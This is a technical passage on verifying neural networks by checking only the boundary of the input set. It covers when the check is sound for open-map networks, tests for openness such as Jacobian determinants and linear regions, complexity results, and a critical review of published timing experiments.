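Very small networks can behave like this. Four ReLUs, applied to x, −x, y and −y, can compute (1 − |x| − |y|, y) exactly. This map also sends every boundary input to a first output of at most 0, and the centre to 1. Liang and colleagues give a smooth example, a network with two inputs, seven tanh neurons and two outputs. On the square [−1, 1]², part of the boundary of its reachable set comes from interior inputs. For such networks they propose a version of the method that skips only those parts of the interior where the network is a homeomorphism.

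### Which safe sets the check can handle

Liang and colleagues require the safe set to be simply connected. In one or two dimensions, this is enough for the boundary check to work, apart from some pathological sets, because it rules out a safe region that surrounds unsafe points.

In three dimensions, the requirement is too weak. Let X be the solid ball of radius 1.5 around the origin, and let N be the identity, which a network can compute with a single linear layer. Let the safe set be the shell of points between 1 and 2 from the origin, which is simply connected. The identity is a homeomorphism, and the boundary of X, a sphere of radius 1.5, lies within the shell. All the stated conditions hold, so the algorithm can return "Safe". But every input less than 1 from the origin is unsafe, and these inputs make up about 30% of the ball's volume. The soundness theorem is therefore false as the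 two papers state it.

A more practical example is avoiding an obstacle, where the outputs are a position in space and the safe set is everything outside a closed box. This safe set is also simply connected, because a loop around the box can slide off over the top. If the reachable set contains the whole box in its interior, no boundary output touches the box and the check misses the collision.

The right condition is that the unsafe set has no bounded piece, as in the theorem above. For a compact safe set with a reasonably regular boundary in n dimensions, this means that the Betti number βₙ₋₁, which counts enclosed pockets, is zero. Simple connectedness makes β₁ zero. This is enough in the plane, where β₁ counts the pockets, but in three dimensions β₂ counts them, and it can be nonzero even when the safe set is simply connected.

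For closed safe sets, no weaker condition on S alone guarantees that the check is sound. If S encloses a pocket of unsafe outputs, let X be the pocket together with its edge and let N be the identity. Then all boundary inputs are safe, but the inputs in the pocket are not. The check is sound, however, for some safe sets that the papers exclude. For example, a solid doughnut is not simply connected, but everything outside it is one unbounded piece.

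Convex safe sets always qualify. Take a point s in S and an unsafe point y, and continue the straight line from s through y. It never re-enters S, because if a later point were in S, convexity would put y in S too. So every unsafe point lies on an unsafe ray that goes off to infinity. The same argument works if just one point s of S can be joined to all the others by straight lines inside S. This covers φ₃, the head-on property of ACAS Xu, whose safe set is not convex. (The ACAS Xu networks use ReLUs, however, so the theorem does not apply to them without further checks.)

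The error does not affect the published experiments. Their safe sets are boxes or, for a model of a pole balanced on a cart, limits on two of the twelve outputs. The experiments on open maps compare the sizes of computed output sets and use no safe set. One remark about applying the method to intermediate layers needs the same correction. According to that remark, the user should cover the boundary outputs of one layer with a simply connected set before moving on to the next. In three or more dimensions, a thin shell is simply connected and could cover those outputs while leaving out the interior. Liang and colleagues give convex polytopes, zonotopes and intervals as examples of covering sets, and these are safe to use because they are all convex.

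### Bounded unsafe sets and the topological degree

Obstacles and other bounded unsafe sets are common enough that the boundary check is worth extending to handle them. Let U be a bounded, connected piece of the unsafe set, and suppose the check has shown that no boundary input lands in U. If N is an open map, then N(X) contains either all of U or none of it. Otherwise, a path inside U from a reachable point to an unreachable one would meet the boundary of N(X), which consists of outputs of boundary inputs. It is therefore enough to pick one point p in U and check whether it is an output.

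Xue and colleagues use this all-or-nothing principle to prove that a system is unsafe. They look for a convex polytope that contains at least one state the system is known to reach. If no path from the boundary of the starting set enters the polytope's interior, the system can reach every state in the polytope. In one example, two quantities both start between 0.1 and 0.3, and a disturbance of at most 0.01 acts on the system for 10 time units. The polytope overlaps an unsafe box in which the first quantity is between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 0.25 and 0.3. So whatever the disturbance, some starting state ends up in the box. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) develops the technique further for ordinary differential equations. Earlier methods needed a box-shaped starting set or covered its boundary with boxes, which made the set of states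 they could prove reachable unnecessarily small.

When a network has as many outputs as inputs, a standard tool from topology can decide whether p is an output by looking only at the boundary. In the plane this is the winding number. Suppose the boundary of X is a single closed curve. Let x go around it once, anticlockwise, and count how many times N(x) goes anticlockwise around p. With points x₁, …, xₖ along the curve, the count is

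w = (θ₁ + … + θₖ) / 2π,

where θᵢ is the signed angle, seen from p, between N(xᵢ) and the next output. This calculation can be fully rigorous. The boundary check already produces an enclosure for each part of the curve. If the enclosure is a closed convex set that does not contain p, it spans less than half a turn as seen from p, so the curve cannot make an extra turn between two points.

The topological degree generalises this to any dimension. Draw a ray from p to infinity and find the boundary inputs whose outputs lie on it. In the plane, let x move along the boundary with X on its left. An input counts as +1 if N(x) crosses the ray anticlockwise as seen from p, and as −1 if it crosses clockwise. In n dimensions the sign comes from a determinant. At a boundary input x, choose n − 1 directions t₁, …, tₙ₋₁ along the boundary so that the matrix with the columns "outward direction, t₁, …,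 tₙ₋₁" has a positive determinant. Then x counts as +1 or −1 according to the sign of

det(v, J(x)t₁, …, J(x)tₙ₋₁),

where v is the direction of the ray and J is the Jacobian. The total does not depend on the choice of ray, as long as the ray crosses the image cleanly. What makes the degree useful is that it also equals a sum over the interior,

degree = sum of the signs of det J(x) over all x in X with N(x) = p,

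provided that det J(x) is non-zero at each of these x. If the determinant has the same sign throughout X, the terms cannot cancel, so the size of the degree is exactly the number of inputs that produce p. A degree of zero then proves that no output lies in U. Any other value proves that every point of U is an output, so the property is false.

| Map and input set | Point p | Degree | Inputs that produce p |
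|---|---|---|---|
| Identity on the ball of radius 1.5 | origin | 1 | 1 |
| Identity on the shell between radii 1.2 and 1.5 | origin | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| (x² − y², 2xy) on the ring between radii ½ and 1 | (0, 0) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| (x² − y², 2xy) on the same ring | (½, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1 − x² − y², y) on the square | (¾, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the safe set is again the shell between radii 1 and 2. All boundary inputs are safe in both cases, but the degree correctly distinguishes the ball, which contains unsafe inputs, from the thinner shell, which does not.

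The last row shows why the determinant has to keep one sign. The folding map's determinant is −2x, which is negative on one side of the fold and positive on the other. The inputs (½, 0) and (−½, 0) both produce p, but their contributions to the degree cancel. So when a map folds, a degree of zero doesn't settle whether p is an output. A non-zero degree proves that p is an output of any continuous network, whether or not the network is an open map.

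This repair does not work for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, because the degree requires equal numbers of both. It is also unnecessary for the usual robustness property, which is that the correct label has the highest score. The outputs that satisfy this property form a convex set, so the unsafe set has no bounded piece.

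## Testing whether a network meets the conditions

A "Safe" answer from the boundary check is a proof only if the network is an open map on the input set, so a verifier has to establish that first. Some architectures guarantee it. For other networks, tests can examine the derivatives, the weights or the linear regions. Most of these tests can only confirm openness, so a network that fails one may still be open.

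### Networks that qualify by construction

Neural ordinary differential equations qualify because the exact flow of a smooth differential equation is invertible. But a computer approximates the flow in small steps, and Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* that these steps can fail to be invertible even when the flow is invertible. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, replaces the flow of dx/dt = f(x) over a time τ with x + τf(x). For f(x) = x² and τ = 0.1, the step is x + 0.1x². On the interval from −10 to 0, both end points give 0, but the input −5 gives −2.5. If outputs of at least −1 are safe, the boundary check passes even though the property is false. The exact flow does not have this problem because it increases with the starting value.

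An invertible residual network is a stack of blocks of the form F(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network with a Lipschitz constant L below 1. This means that two outputs of g are never further apart than L times the distance between the inputs. By the triangle inequality,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖,

so different inputs give different outputs. To recover the input behind an output y, start anywhere and repeatedly replace x by y − g(x). Each round multiplies the error by at most L. Every block is therefore a homeomorphism, and so is the stack. The limit of 1 is sharp. For example, x − c·ReLU(x) increases everywhere if c is below 1, is flat for positive x if c = 1, and folds if c is larger.

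If the activations have slopes between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do, L is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices in g. (The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector.) Training must keep these norms small to guarantee that a residual network meets the condition, and ordinary training does not do this. An Euler step is also a residual block, so it is invertible under the same condition. For example, x² has Lipschitz constant 20 on the interval from −10 to 0, so every Euler step shorter than 0.05 is invertible on that interval.

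Other designs split the input into two parts, u and v, and map (u, v) to (u, v + t(u)), where t can be any network. Subtracting t(u) undoes the step. All these architectures have as many outputs as inputs, but a full-rank linear layer with fewer outputs can follow them. That layer is an open map, and a composition of open maps is open.

### The Jacobian determinant

For a trained network with smooth activations and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, Liang and colleagues examine the determinant of the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with L layers and a linear output is

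J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) W₁,

where each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slopes of the activations in layer i. Interval arithmetic bounds the input of each neuron over the set X, then its slope, then the entries of J, and finally the determinant. If the resulting interval excludes zero, the network is invertible near every point of X and therefore open.

The map (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) from the previous section illustrates this on the rectangle [0, 1] × [0, 7]. Its Jacobian determinant is e²ˣ, which is at least 1. Interval arithmetic on the whole rectangle does not establish this bound, because it treats the four entries of the Jacobian as independent, and each of them can be positive or negative. If the rectangle is cut into 28 squares of side 0.5, the computed lower bound is above 0.5 on every square. For example, on the square with x and y between 0 and 0.5, the computed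 determinant lies between 0.77 and 3.35.

The map is therefore open on the rectangle, and the boundary check is valid. This holds even though the rectangle is longer than 2π in the y direction, which means the map is not one-to-one there.

Proving that a network is one-to-one requires a stronger condition. Suppose X is convex and there is a single matrix M for which the spectral norm of MJ(x) − I is at most some q < 1 at every x in X. Then M·N(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant of at most q, so N is one-to-one by the argument for residual blocks. A natural choice for M is an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at the centre of X.

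If the interval for the determinant contains zero, the test is inconclusive. The interval may simply be too wide, and even a true zero need not matter, since x³ has slope zero at the origin but is a homeomorphism. Đinh and Pham (2021), in *On definable open continuous mappings*, prove an exact criterion for a wide class of maps, which includes ReLU networks and, on bounded sets, tanh and sigmoid networks. On a connected open set, such a map between spaces of equal dimension is open exactly when

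- each output comes from only finitely many inputs, and
- the determinant never changes sign, at the points where the derivative exists.

The sign of the determinant can also disprove openness. If the determinant is clearly positive at one input and clearly negative at another, the network is not open on any connected open set that contains both.

Bounding a determinant becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because the intervals widen with every multiplication. Liang and colleagues describe the test as computationally prohibitive in practice. The feedforward networks they tested this way have only two or three inputs.

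### Layers that never widen

For some networks, the weights alone settle the question. Liang and colleagues prove that a network is open if it meets three conditions:

- no layer has more neurons than the layer before it;
- every weight matrix has full rank;
- every activation function is continuous and strictly monotonic, like sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of replacing them by zero).

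The proof goes layer by layer. A full-rank matrix with at least as many columns as rows sends a ball to a solid ellipsoid, so the affine part of each layer is an open map. A strictly monotonic continuous function sends open intervals to open intervals, so applying it to each entry is also an open map.

This test does not depend on the input set and allows fewer outputs than inputs. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs passes if it uses leaky ReLUs and its weight matrices have full rank. Matrices with random entries almost always have full rank, and nearly all the random networks that Liang and colleagues generated passed. Compression methods that reduce the rank of weight matrices can make a network fail.

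Plain ReLU does not meet the conditions because it is not strictly monotonic, but the boundary check still works for many ReLU networks whose layers never widen. Suppose N is such a network with full-rank weight matrices, and each ReLU is replaced by a leaky ReLU with slope α on negative numbers. The new network is an open map, so any linear function of its outputs reaches its maximum over X on the boundary of X. As α shrinks to zero, the new network's outputs approach those of N uniformly on X, so the same is true of N. Checking the boundary is therefore enough for any safe set defined by linear inequalities, such as a box or the set in which the correct label has the highest score. This argument goes beyond the published theorem.

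### When only the later layers qualify

Many networks widen at first and narrow later. Liang and colleagues give an example with 2 inputs, hidden layers of 4 and 3 sigmoid neurons, and 2 outputs, with the square [−0.5, 0.5]² as the input set. They infer that this network is not a homeomorphism because interval arithmetic does not exclude a zero determinant. That inference is invalid, but the conclusion is correct because, with the published weights, the determinant is about 0.003 at the corner (0.5, 0.5) and −0.002 at (−0.5, −0.5). The network is therefore not open on the square, and the boundary theorem does not apply to it as a whole.

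The layers after the first one narrow from 4 to 3 to 2, have full-rank weights and use sigmoids, so together they form an open map. The method therefore starts with an ordinary whole-set step and switches to the boundary afterwards:

1. Propagate the whole square through the first layer with intervals. The result is a four-dimensional box, [0.5437, 0.8487] × [0.5995, 0.7481] × [0.7426, 0.9300] × [0.2731, 0.3641].
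2. Take the eight faces of this box.
3. Propagate each face through the remaining layers and draw a box around all eight results.

The actual outputs of the first layer form a curved two-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. This surface has no interior there, so every point on it is a boundary point, and checking only the boundary would save nothing. The four-dimensional box that contains the surface does have an interior. Once the final box is known to contain every output from the faces of the four-dimensional box, the theorem guarantees that it also contains every output from the interior.

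| Output | Whole box | Eight faces | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8952 to 1.2753 | 0.9040 to 1.2640 | 5.29% |
| Second | −0.2896 to 0.2783 | −0.2656 to 0.2449 | 10.11% |

The paper lists the two percentages in reverse order. The improvement comes only from the later layers, because any error from the first layer is already in the box. It is also likely to be small when the first layer is much wider than the input. In the ACAS Xu networks, five inputs feed 50 neurons, so the box would have 100 faces, each with 49 dimensions.

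### One sign on every linear region

ReLU networks that widen need a different test. The signs of the neurons' inputs divide the input space into linear regions, and on each region the network is a single affine function Ax + b. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, every A is square and has a determinant. A continuous piecewise affine map from ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ is open exactly when the determinants on all regions have the same non-zero sign. Đinh and Pham derive this result, which they credit to Scholtes, from their theorem. *An Open Newton Method for Piecewise Smooth Systems* (Radons, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) states a local version. For a box X, only the regions that overlap its interior matter.

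The reason is easiest to see with two regions separated by a flat wall. *Detecting invariant expanding cones for generating word sets to identify chaos* (2020) explains that if the determinants in the two regions have opposite signs, the map sends both regions to the same side of the wall's image, like paper folded along a crease. For example, the ReLU map (1 − |x| − |y|, y) from the previous section folds the plane along the line x = 0 because its determinant is −1 where x is positive and 1 where x is negative.

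As with smooth maps, one sign does not make a network one-to-one. Eight ReLUs can compute

F(x, y) = (|x| − |y|, |x + y| − |x − y|).

F has eight linear regions, and the determinant is 2 on each of them, so F is open. But F is not a homeomorphism, because (x, y) and (−x, −y) always have the same output. A piecewise affine map on the whole space is a homeomorphism if, for each r from 1 to n, the determinant of the first r rows and columns of A has the same non-zero sign on all regions. F fails this stricter test at r = 1, where the determinant is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x.

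*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) introduces an algorithm for listing all the linear regions of a network and applies this stricter test. Several networks passed, including one with 248 regions and another with 93,298 regions that took 44 hours to list. These networks predict the state of a physical system a fraction of a second ahead. Such maps are often close to the identity, which may explain why they do not fold.

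A network fails the conditions if it has even one region where fewer than n neurons in some layer are active, because A then has rank below n and its determinant is zero. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) similarly concludes that, in practice, a ReLU layer's output determines its input only where enough neurons are active.

Interval bounds on the determinant can sometimes replace listing the regions. Liang and colleagues rule out these bounds for ReLU networks because ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the one-sign criterion removes this obstacle. Each neuron's slope is taken to be 0 if the neuron is inactive throughout X, 1 if it is active throughout X, and the interval [0, 1] otherwise. The resulting interval for the determinant contains the determinant of every region in X, so if it excludes zero, all of these determinants have the same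 sign.

Cui and colleagues test whether a ReLU network is one-to-one on a box. They search the box for two inputs that have the same output and are as far apart as possible. The network is one-to-one on the box exactly when this largest distance is zero. Each ReLU becomes a set of linear inequalities with a variable that must be 0 or 1, so a standard mixed-integer solver can do the search. Repeating the search for different box sizes finds the largest box on which the network is one-to-one. For a random network with one input and two layers of ten ReLUs, this gave intervals that extend 0.157, 0.322 and 0.214 to either side of three chosen points. A one-to-one network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs is open, so passing the test shows openness, but networks like F that are open without being one-to-one fail it.

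### How hard these questions are

No test can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network, unless P = NP. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that deciding whether even a single ReLU layer is one-to-one (injective) is coNP-complete. Because the problem is in coNP, there is always a short proof when a layer is not one-to-one. The proof is a linear region in which the weight vectors of the active neurons do not span the input space. Puthawala and colleagues had earlier proved that a layer is one-to-one exactly when no such region exists.

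A one-to-one ReLU layer therefore needs at least twice as many neurons as inputs. Biases do not affect this result, so we can consider a layer without them. In such a layer, a neuron that is active at x is inactive at −x. The neurons active at x and those active at −x therefore form two separate groups. The weight vectors of each group must span the input space, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs.

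Deciding injectivity is manageable when there are few inputs. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a bad region by switching on one neuron at a time. It takes at most d steps, where d is the number of inputs, and considers at most d + 1 candidates at each step. For five inputs, the search has about 6⁵ = 7,776 branches, however many neurons there are. The earlier bound for a layer with 50 neurons was on the order of 50⁵, or about 312 million regions. Deciding injectivity for a deep network is at least as hard as for a single layer. These results do not determine how hard it is to decide openness.

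The same paper shows that verification itself is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and the property "the output is at most t". Earlier hardness proofs needed either several outputs or many layers. The new proof works for any fixed threshold t and any fixed input set that contains a small ball, so verification remains hard in the worst case even when restricted to tiny perturbations. Without biases, multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the network has a positive output anywhere, it therefore has one arbitrarily close to the origin, and biases can move the origin to any point of the input set.

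*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that simple enumeration is essentially the fastest way to answer several basic questions about a network, including whether its output is ever positive. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory. For a network with ℓ layers, width n and d inputs, enumeration takes time proportional to about n^((ℓ−1)d). Checking only the boundary replaces a d-dimensional set with faces of d − 1 dimensions, which reduces the exponent slightly, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

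### Removing the cells that pass

If the network fails on X as a whole, it may still be open on most of X. Liang and colleagues use this in an algorithm that skips part of the interior:

1. Cut X into small cells and run the determinant test on each one.
2. Let A be the union of the cells that pass and do not touch the boundary of X.
3. Propagate everything in X outside A, including the edge of A. If all the results lie in the safe set, answer "Safe".

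Their example is the network with seven tanh neurons from the previous section, for which checking the boundary of the square [−1, 1]² is not enough. They cut the square into 40,000 cells, of which 31,473 pass. The 8,527 cells that fail have to be propagated, and so do 544 cells that pass but touch the boundary of the square. The total to propagate is 9,071 cells, or 23% of the original 40,000.

The theorem behind the algorithm requires the network to be a homeomorphism on all of A, but the test examines each cell separately, so two distant cells could both pass and still share some outputs. This does not make the "Safe" answers wrong for smooth networks, as long as the safe set has no enclosed pockets. A non-zero determinant at every point of A makes the network open on the interior of A. The boundary theorem then applies to A, and the algorithm already propagates the edge of A. By the same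 argument, the 544 cells at the boundary can join A if the algorithm propagates their outer edges, which is a small improvement because the edges are line segments instead of squares.

With ReLU networks, testing cells one at a time is unsound. Suppose a verifier cuts the square [−1, 1]² into 40,000 cells and applies the one-sign criterion to the map (x, y) ↦ (1 − |x| − |y|, y) on each of them. The fold at x = 0 runs along the edges between cells, so every cell passes. The algorithm then propagates only the outermost ring of cells, where the first output is at most 0.01. If the safe set is "first output at most 0.5", the algorithm returns "Safe", although the first output is 1 at the centre of the square. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that neighbouring cells in A have determinants of the same sign.

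Using smaller cells increases the share of cells that the algorithm can skip. In two dimensions, the determinant of a smooth network is typically zero along curves, and the cells that fail form a narrow band around those curves. Halving the side of the cells quadruples their total number but only roughly doubles the number that fail. In d dimensions, halving the side multiplies the total by 2ᵈ and the number of failures by about 2ᵈ⁻¹, so the method is practical only for networks with few inputs.

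## What the boundary check saves in practice

The boundary check replaces a box with its faces, which each have one dimension fewer, but there are more of them to check. Whether this saves time depends mainly on how finely a verifier has to divide the input set before its bounds are tight enough.

### Counting cells

Cutting every side of a box with d inputs into k equal parts gives kᵈ cells. Each of the 2d faces has d − 1 free inputs, so the boundary has 2d·kᵈ⁻¹ cells. The ratio of boundary cells to cells in the whole box is 2d/k, so the boundary has fewer cells only if k is greater than 2d.

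| Inputs d | Parts per side k | Cells in the whole box | Cells on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 20 | 3,200,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 49,152 |

The row with k = 100 describes the small tanh network for which Liang and colleagues proved the property by checking 400 pieces of the square's edge. With the same interval bounds, the whole-set check succeeded with 10,000 cells.

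For an image with 784 pixels, if the verifier cuts each pixel's range into k parts, the boundary check needs fewer computations than the whole-set check only when k exceeds 1,568. At k = 1,568, both checks need the same number of computations, a number with 2,506 digits. Without any cutting, the whole-set check needs one computation and the boundary check needs 1,568.

The formula assumes that both checks need the same k. In practice, the faces often pass with fewer cuts, because fixing one input makes each face a smaller set with a smaller error. This matters most when there are many inputs. With 12 inputs, a boundary check that succeeds on the uncut faces covers 24 sets, while a whole-set check that has to halve every side covers 4,096.

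### Invertible networks

In their 2023 experiments, Liang and colleagues first run the check on the uncut set. If the check fails, they cut every side into two parts, then three, and so on until the answer is "Safe". The total time includes the failed rounds.

They timed two networks with two inputs this way. One is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) that models a spiral. The input set is a square of side 1, the model runs for 6 time units, and the reachability tool CORA propagates zonotopes. The other is a network with five hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons, on the square [−1, 1]². For this one they used polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. All times are in seconds:

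| Parts per side | Spiral, whole set | Spiral, boundary | Sigmoid, whole set | Sigmoid, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 29.9 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 106.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 111.7 | 159.6 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 235.0 | 220.8 (safe) | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 325.3 | | 37.2 | 28.5 (safe) |
| 6 | 477.5 | | 54.5 | |
| 7 | 671.3 (safe) | | 73.9 | |
| 8 | | | 95.5 (safe) | |
| Total | 1,856 | 516 | 306 | 86 |

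The boundary check took 72% less time in total on both networks, although it was slower in each of the first three rounds. The two checks took about the same time at four parts per side, where the square has 16 cells and its edge has 16 pieces. On the sigmoid network, the ratio of the two times was 3.8, 1.9, 1.3, 0.96 and 0.77 in the first five rounds. The formula 2d/k predicts 4, 2, 1.3, 1 and 0.8. A piece of the edge therefore takes about as long to propagate as a square cell, and the boundary check saves time because it has fewer pieces to propagate.

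Much of that advantage comes from the edge passing the check with coarser pieces than the whole square. On the spiral, 16 edge pieces were enough, while the square needed 49 cells, seven per side. If the edge had also needed seven pieces per side, it would have had 28 pieces, only 43% fewer than 49.

Total time is the right measure for a user who has to search for a sufficient k, but a user who already knows it only has to run the successful round. In that round, the boundary check took 67% less time on the spiral (221 seconds against 671) and 70% less on the sigmoid network, so the failed rounds make little difference to the percentage saved here.

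In their 2022 paper, Liang and colleagues reported only successful rounds. They used DeepZ, a zonotope tool from 2018, on a larger network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons. The running time fell by 91.6%, from 0.74 to 0.06 seconds. The number of pieces fell from 64 to 20, which accounts for a 69% reduction in time. They do not explain the rest, and with times this short, fixed overhead such as starting the tool can distort the comparison.

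The savings were smaller on a network with three inputs. For each of three cubes with sides between 0.9 and 1, the boundary check succeeded on the six uncut faces in 4.1 to 4.4 seconds. The whole-set check failed on the uncut cube and succeeded after the cube was cut into eight, which took 6.4 to 6.7 seconds including the failed attempt. The boundary check therefore saved about 35%, or 26 to 28% excluding the failed attempt. Checking six pieces instead of eight would be expected to save 25%.

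These times appear to leave out the test of whether the network is invertible. One uncut cube took about 0.7 seconds, so six faces account for the full 4.1 to 4.4 seconds. The boundary check saved only about 2.3 seconds, so a determinant test that takes longer than that would cancel the gain, though neural ODEs don't need the test.

Both feedforward networks are also unusual in that their outputs barely change with their inputs. The proofs show that each output of the sigmoid network varies by at most 0.0006 over a square of side 2. The outputs of the network with three inputs vary by at most 0.00003 over a cube of side 1. The results may not apply to networks whose outputs change substantially over the input set.

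### The cartpole with 12 inputs

The largest neural ODE in the 2023 paper models a pole balanced on a moving cart. It has 12 inputs, each between −0.001 and 0.001, and runs for 1.1 time units. Without subdivision, the whole-set check failed on the input box, but the boundary check proved the property on the box's 24 faces in about 7,400 seconds, or roughly five minutes per face.

Liang and colleagues give no time for a successful whole-set check. A verifier could halve just four well-chosen inputs, and if all 16 resulting cells passed, the whole-set check would be faster than the boundary check. Halving all 12 inputs would produce 4,096 cells and take about two weeks at five minutes per cell. The experiment therefore shows that the boundary check can succeed where a single whole-set computation fails, but not which approach is faster.

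The cartpole and spiral benchmarks both come from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments allowed two hours for each computation. The boundary check on the cartpole would have slightly exceeded that limit, though the two groups used different computers.

### A network that is not invertible

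Liang and colleagues tested their subset algorithm, which skips interior cells that pass the determinant test, on a sigmoid network with two inputs and three hidden layers. Checking the whole input set required dividing it into 50 equal cells and took 47.3 seconds. The algorithm skipped 46% of the set, and propagating the rest took 25.2 seconds.

Checking only the boundary took 47% less time than checking the whole set, in line with the share of cells skipped. The determinant test added 10.4 seconds, which offset almost half of that reduction, so the total was 35.6 seconds, 24.7% less than the whole-set check. In the 2022 paper, a similar experiment with DeepZ cut the time by 12%, but both runs took around 0.05 seconds.

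### Networks that never widen

Liang and colleagues generated six random-weight networks that are open maps because their layers never widen. For these, they compared the size of the computed output sets instead of the time to a proof. Two of the networks have four or five inputs and two outputs, two have 50 inputs and 10 outputs, and two have 80 inputs and about 60 outputs. The input sets are boxes centred on zero.

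They ran three whole-set methods, first on the box and then on its boundary: interval bound propagation (IBP), DeepZ, and Verisig 2.0, a tool for neural network controllers that uses Taylor models. For each output, they divided the width of the range computed from the boundary by the width computed from the whole box. The average reductions in their tables are often smaller than those in their written summary:

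| Method | Inputs | Average reduction in width, from the tables | Reduction in the written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 or 5 | 6–11% | 3–25% |
| DeepZ | 4 or 5 | 10–18% | 25–40% |
| DeepZ | 50 | 7–23% | 25–40% |
| DeepZ | 80 | 2–6% | 25–40% |
| Verisig 2.0 | 4 or 5 | 24–81% | 20–80% |

The largest reduction for any single output in the DeepZ tables is 24.3%, which is below the summary's range for DeepZ. The summary's range for IBP, 3–25%, fits the DeepZ results much better, so it may be listed under the wrong method.

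The tables do not show the extra computation needed for the DeepZ reductions. A box with 80 inputs has 160 faces. If each face takes about as long to propagate as the whole box, as in the timed experiments, the verifier does 160 times as much work to make the output ranges 2 to 6% narrower. A gain this small matters only when the whole-set check barely fails to prove the property. On all six networks, the gain with DeepZ was larger for the largest box than for the smallest, which makes sense because larger boxes cause more over-approximation error for the boundary check to remove.

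The Verisig results look much better, but they may reflect a weak baseline. For an open map, the true range of each output is the same over the box as over its boundary. The range computed from the boundary still contains the true range, so a reduction of 81% means that the whole-set range was more than five times as wide as necessary. That is very poor for a network with 16 neurons and inputs between −0.2 and 0.2. On the same network and box, using the boundary reduced the ranges by 11% with IBP and 17% with DeepZ. With better settings for the Taylor models, the boundary check might therefore improve the ranges much less.

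Liang and colleagues also timed Verisig, and the boundary check was faster in three of six cases. In the best case it took 0.14 seconds instead of 1.37, and in the worst it took 8.1 seconds instead of 3.9.

### Stronger whole-set checks

In all the experiments that required cutting, the whole-set check cut the input set into equal cells. This makes the boundary check look better than it would against a tool that splits only the cells that fail. For an open map and a convex safe set, the outputs closest to the edge of the safe set come from boundary inputs, so cells deep inside the input set tend to pass while still large.

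Suppose a verifier needs cells 1/128 as wide as a square, but only where they touch the square's boundary. A uniform grid over the whole square has 16,384 cells, 32 times as many as the 512 pieces needed to cover the boundary alone. If the verifier instead starts with the whole square and repeatedly quarters only the cells that touch the boundary, it ends up with 1,444 cells, less than 3 times as many as the boundary check uses. This selective check of the whole set also doesn't require the network to be an open map.

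None of the experiments includes branch and bound over neurons, which the strongest current verifiers use. The networks have at most 80 inputs, and none comes from the field's annual competition. Liang and colleagues list state-of-the-art tools and more practical networks as future work. So there is good evidence that the boundary check speeds up uniform splitting on networks with two or three inputs, but hardly any that it would help a modern verifier.

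### Later tests on neural ODEs

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, tested the boundary check independently. They used a spiral with two inputs and a system with five inputs that settles at a fixed point. They ran both CORA and their own method, which is implemented in the interval tool TIRA. Their method computes a box around all outputs by solving a single differential equation of twice the dimension, which tracks the lower and upper bounds together. They did not split the input sets or the faces.

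| Method | Spiral, 2 inputs (seconds) | Fixed-point system, 5 inputs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 19.6 | 13.2 |
| CORA, boundary | 70.8 | 109.1 |
| TIRA, whole set | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| TIRA, boundary | 2.84 | 7.06 |

The boundary check took about four times as long as the whole-set check on the spiral, which has four edges, and a little over eight times as long on the fixed-point system, which has ten faces. Sayed and colleagues describe the approach as efficient because the computation it needs grows linearly with the dimension. The number of uncut faces does grow linearly, but the whole-set check needs only one computation in any dimension.

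In return, the researchers' measure of the size of CORA's output sets fell by 29% on the spiral and by 4 to 11% on the fixed-point system, depending on the pair of outputs. With TIRA, the measure halved on the spiral but did not change on the fixed-point system. With a variant of the TIRA method, it did not improve on either. How much the boundary helps therefore depends on the method that propagates the faces.

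The same researchers later built a complete verifier for neural ODEs, described in *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026). It first searches for counterexamples, then propagates the whole input set with the fast interval method and halves any cell that fails. It does not use the boundary check.

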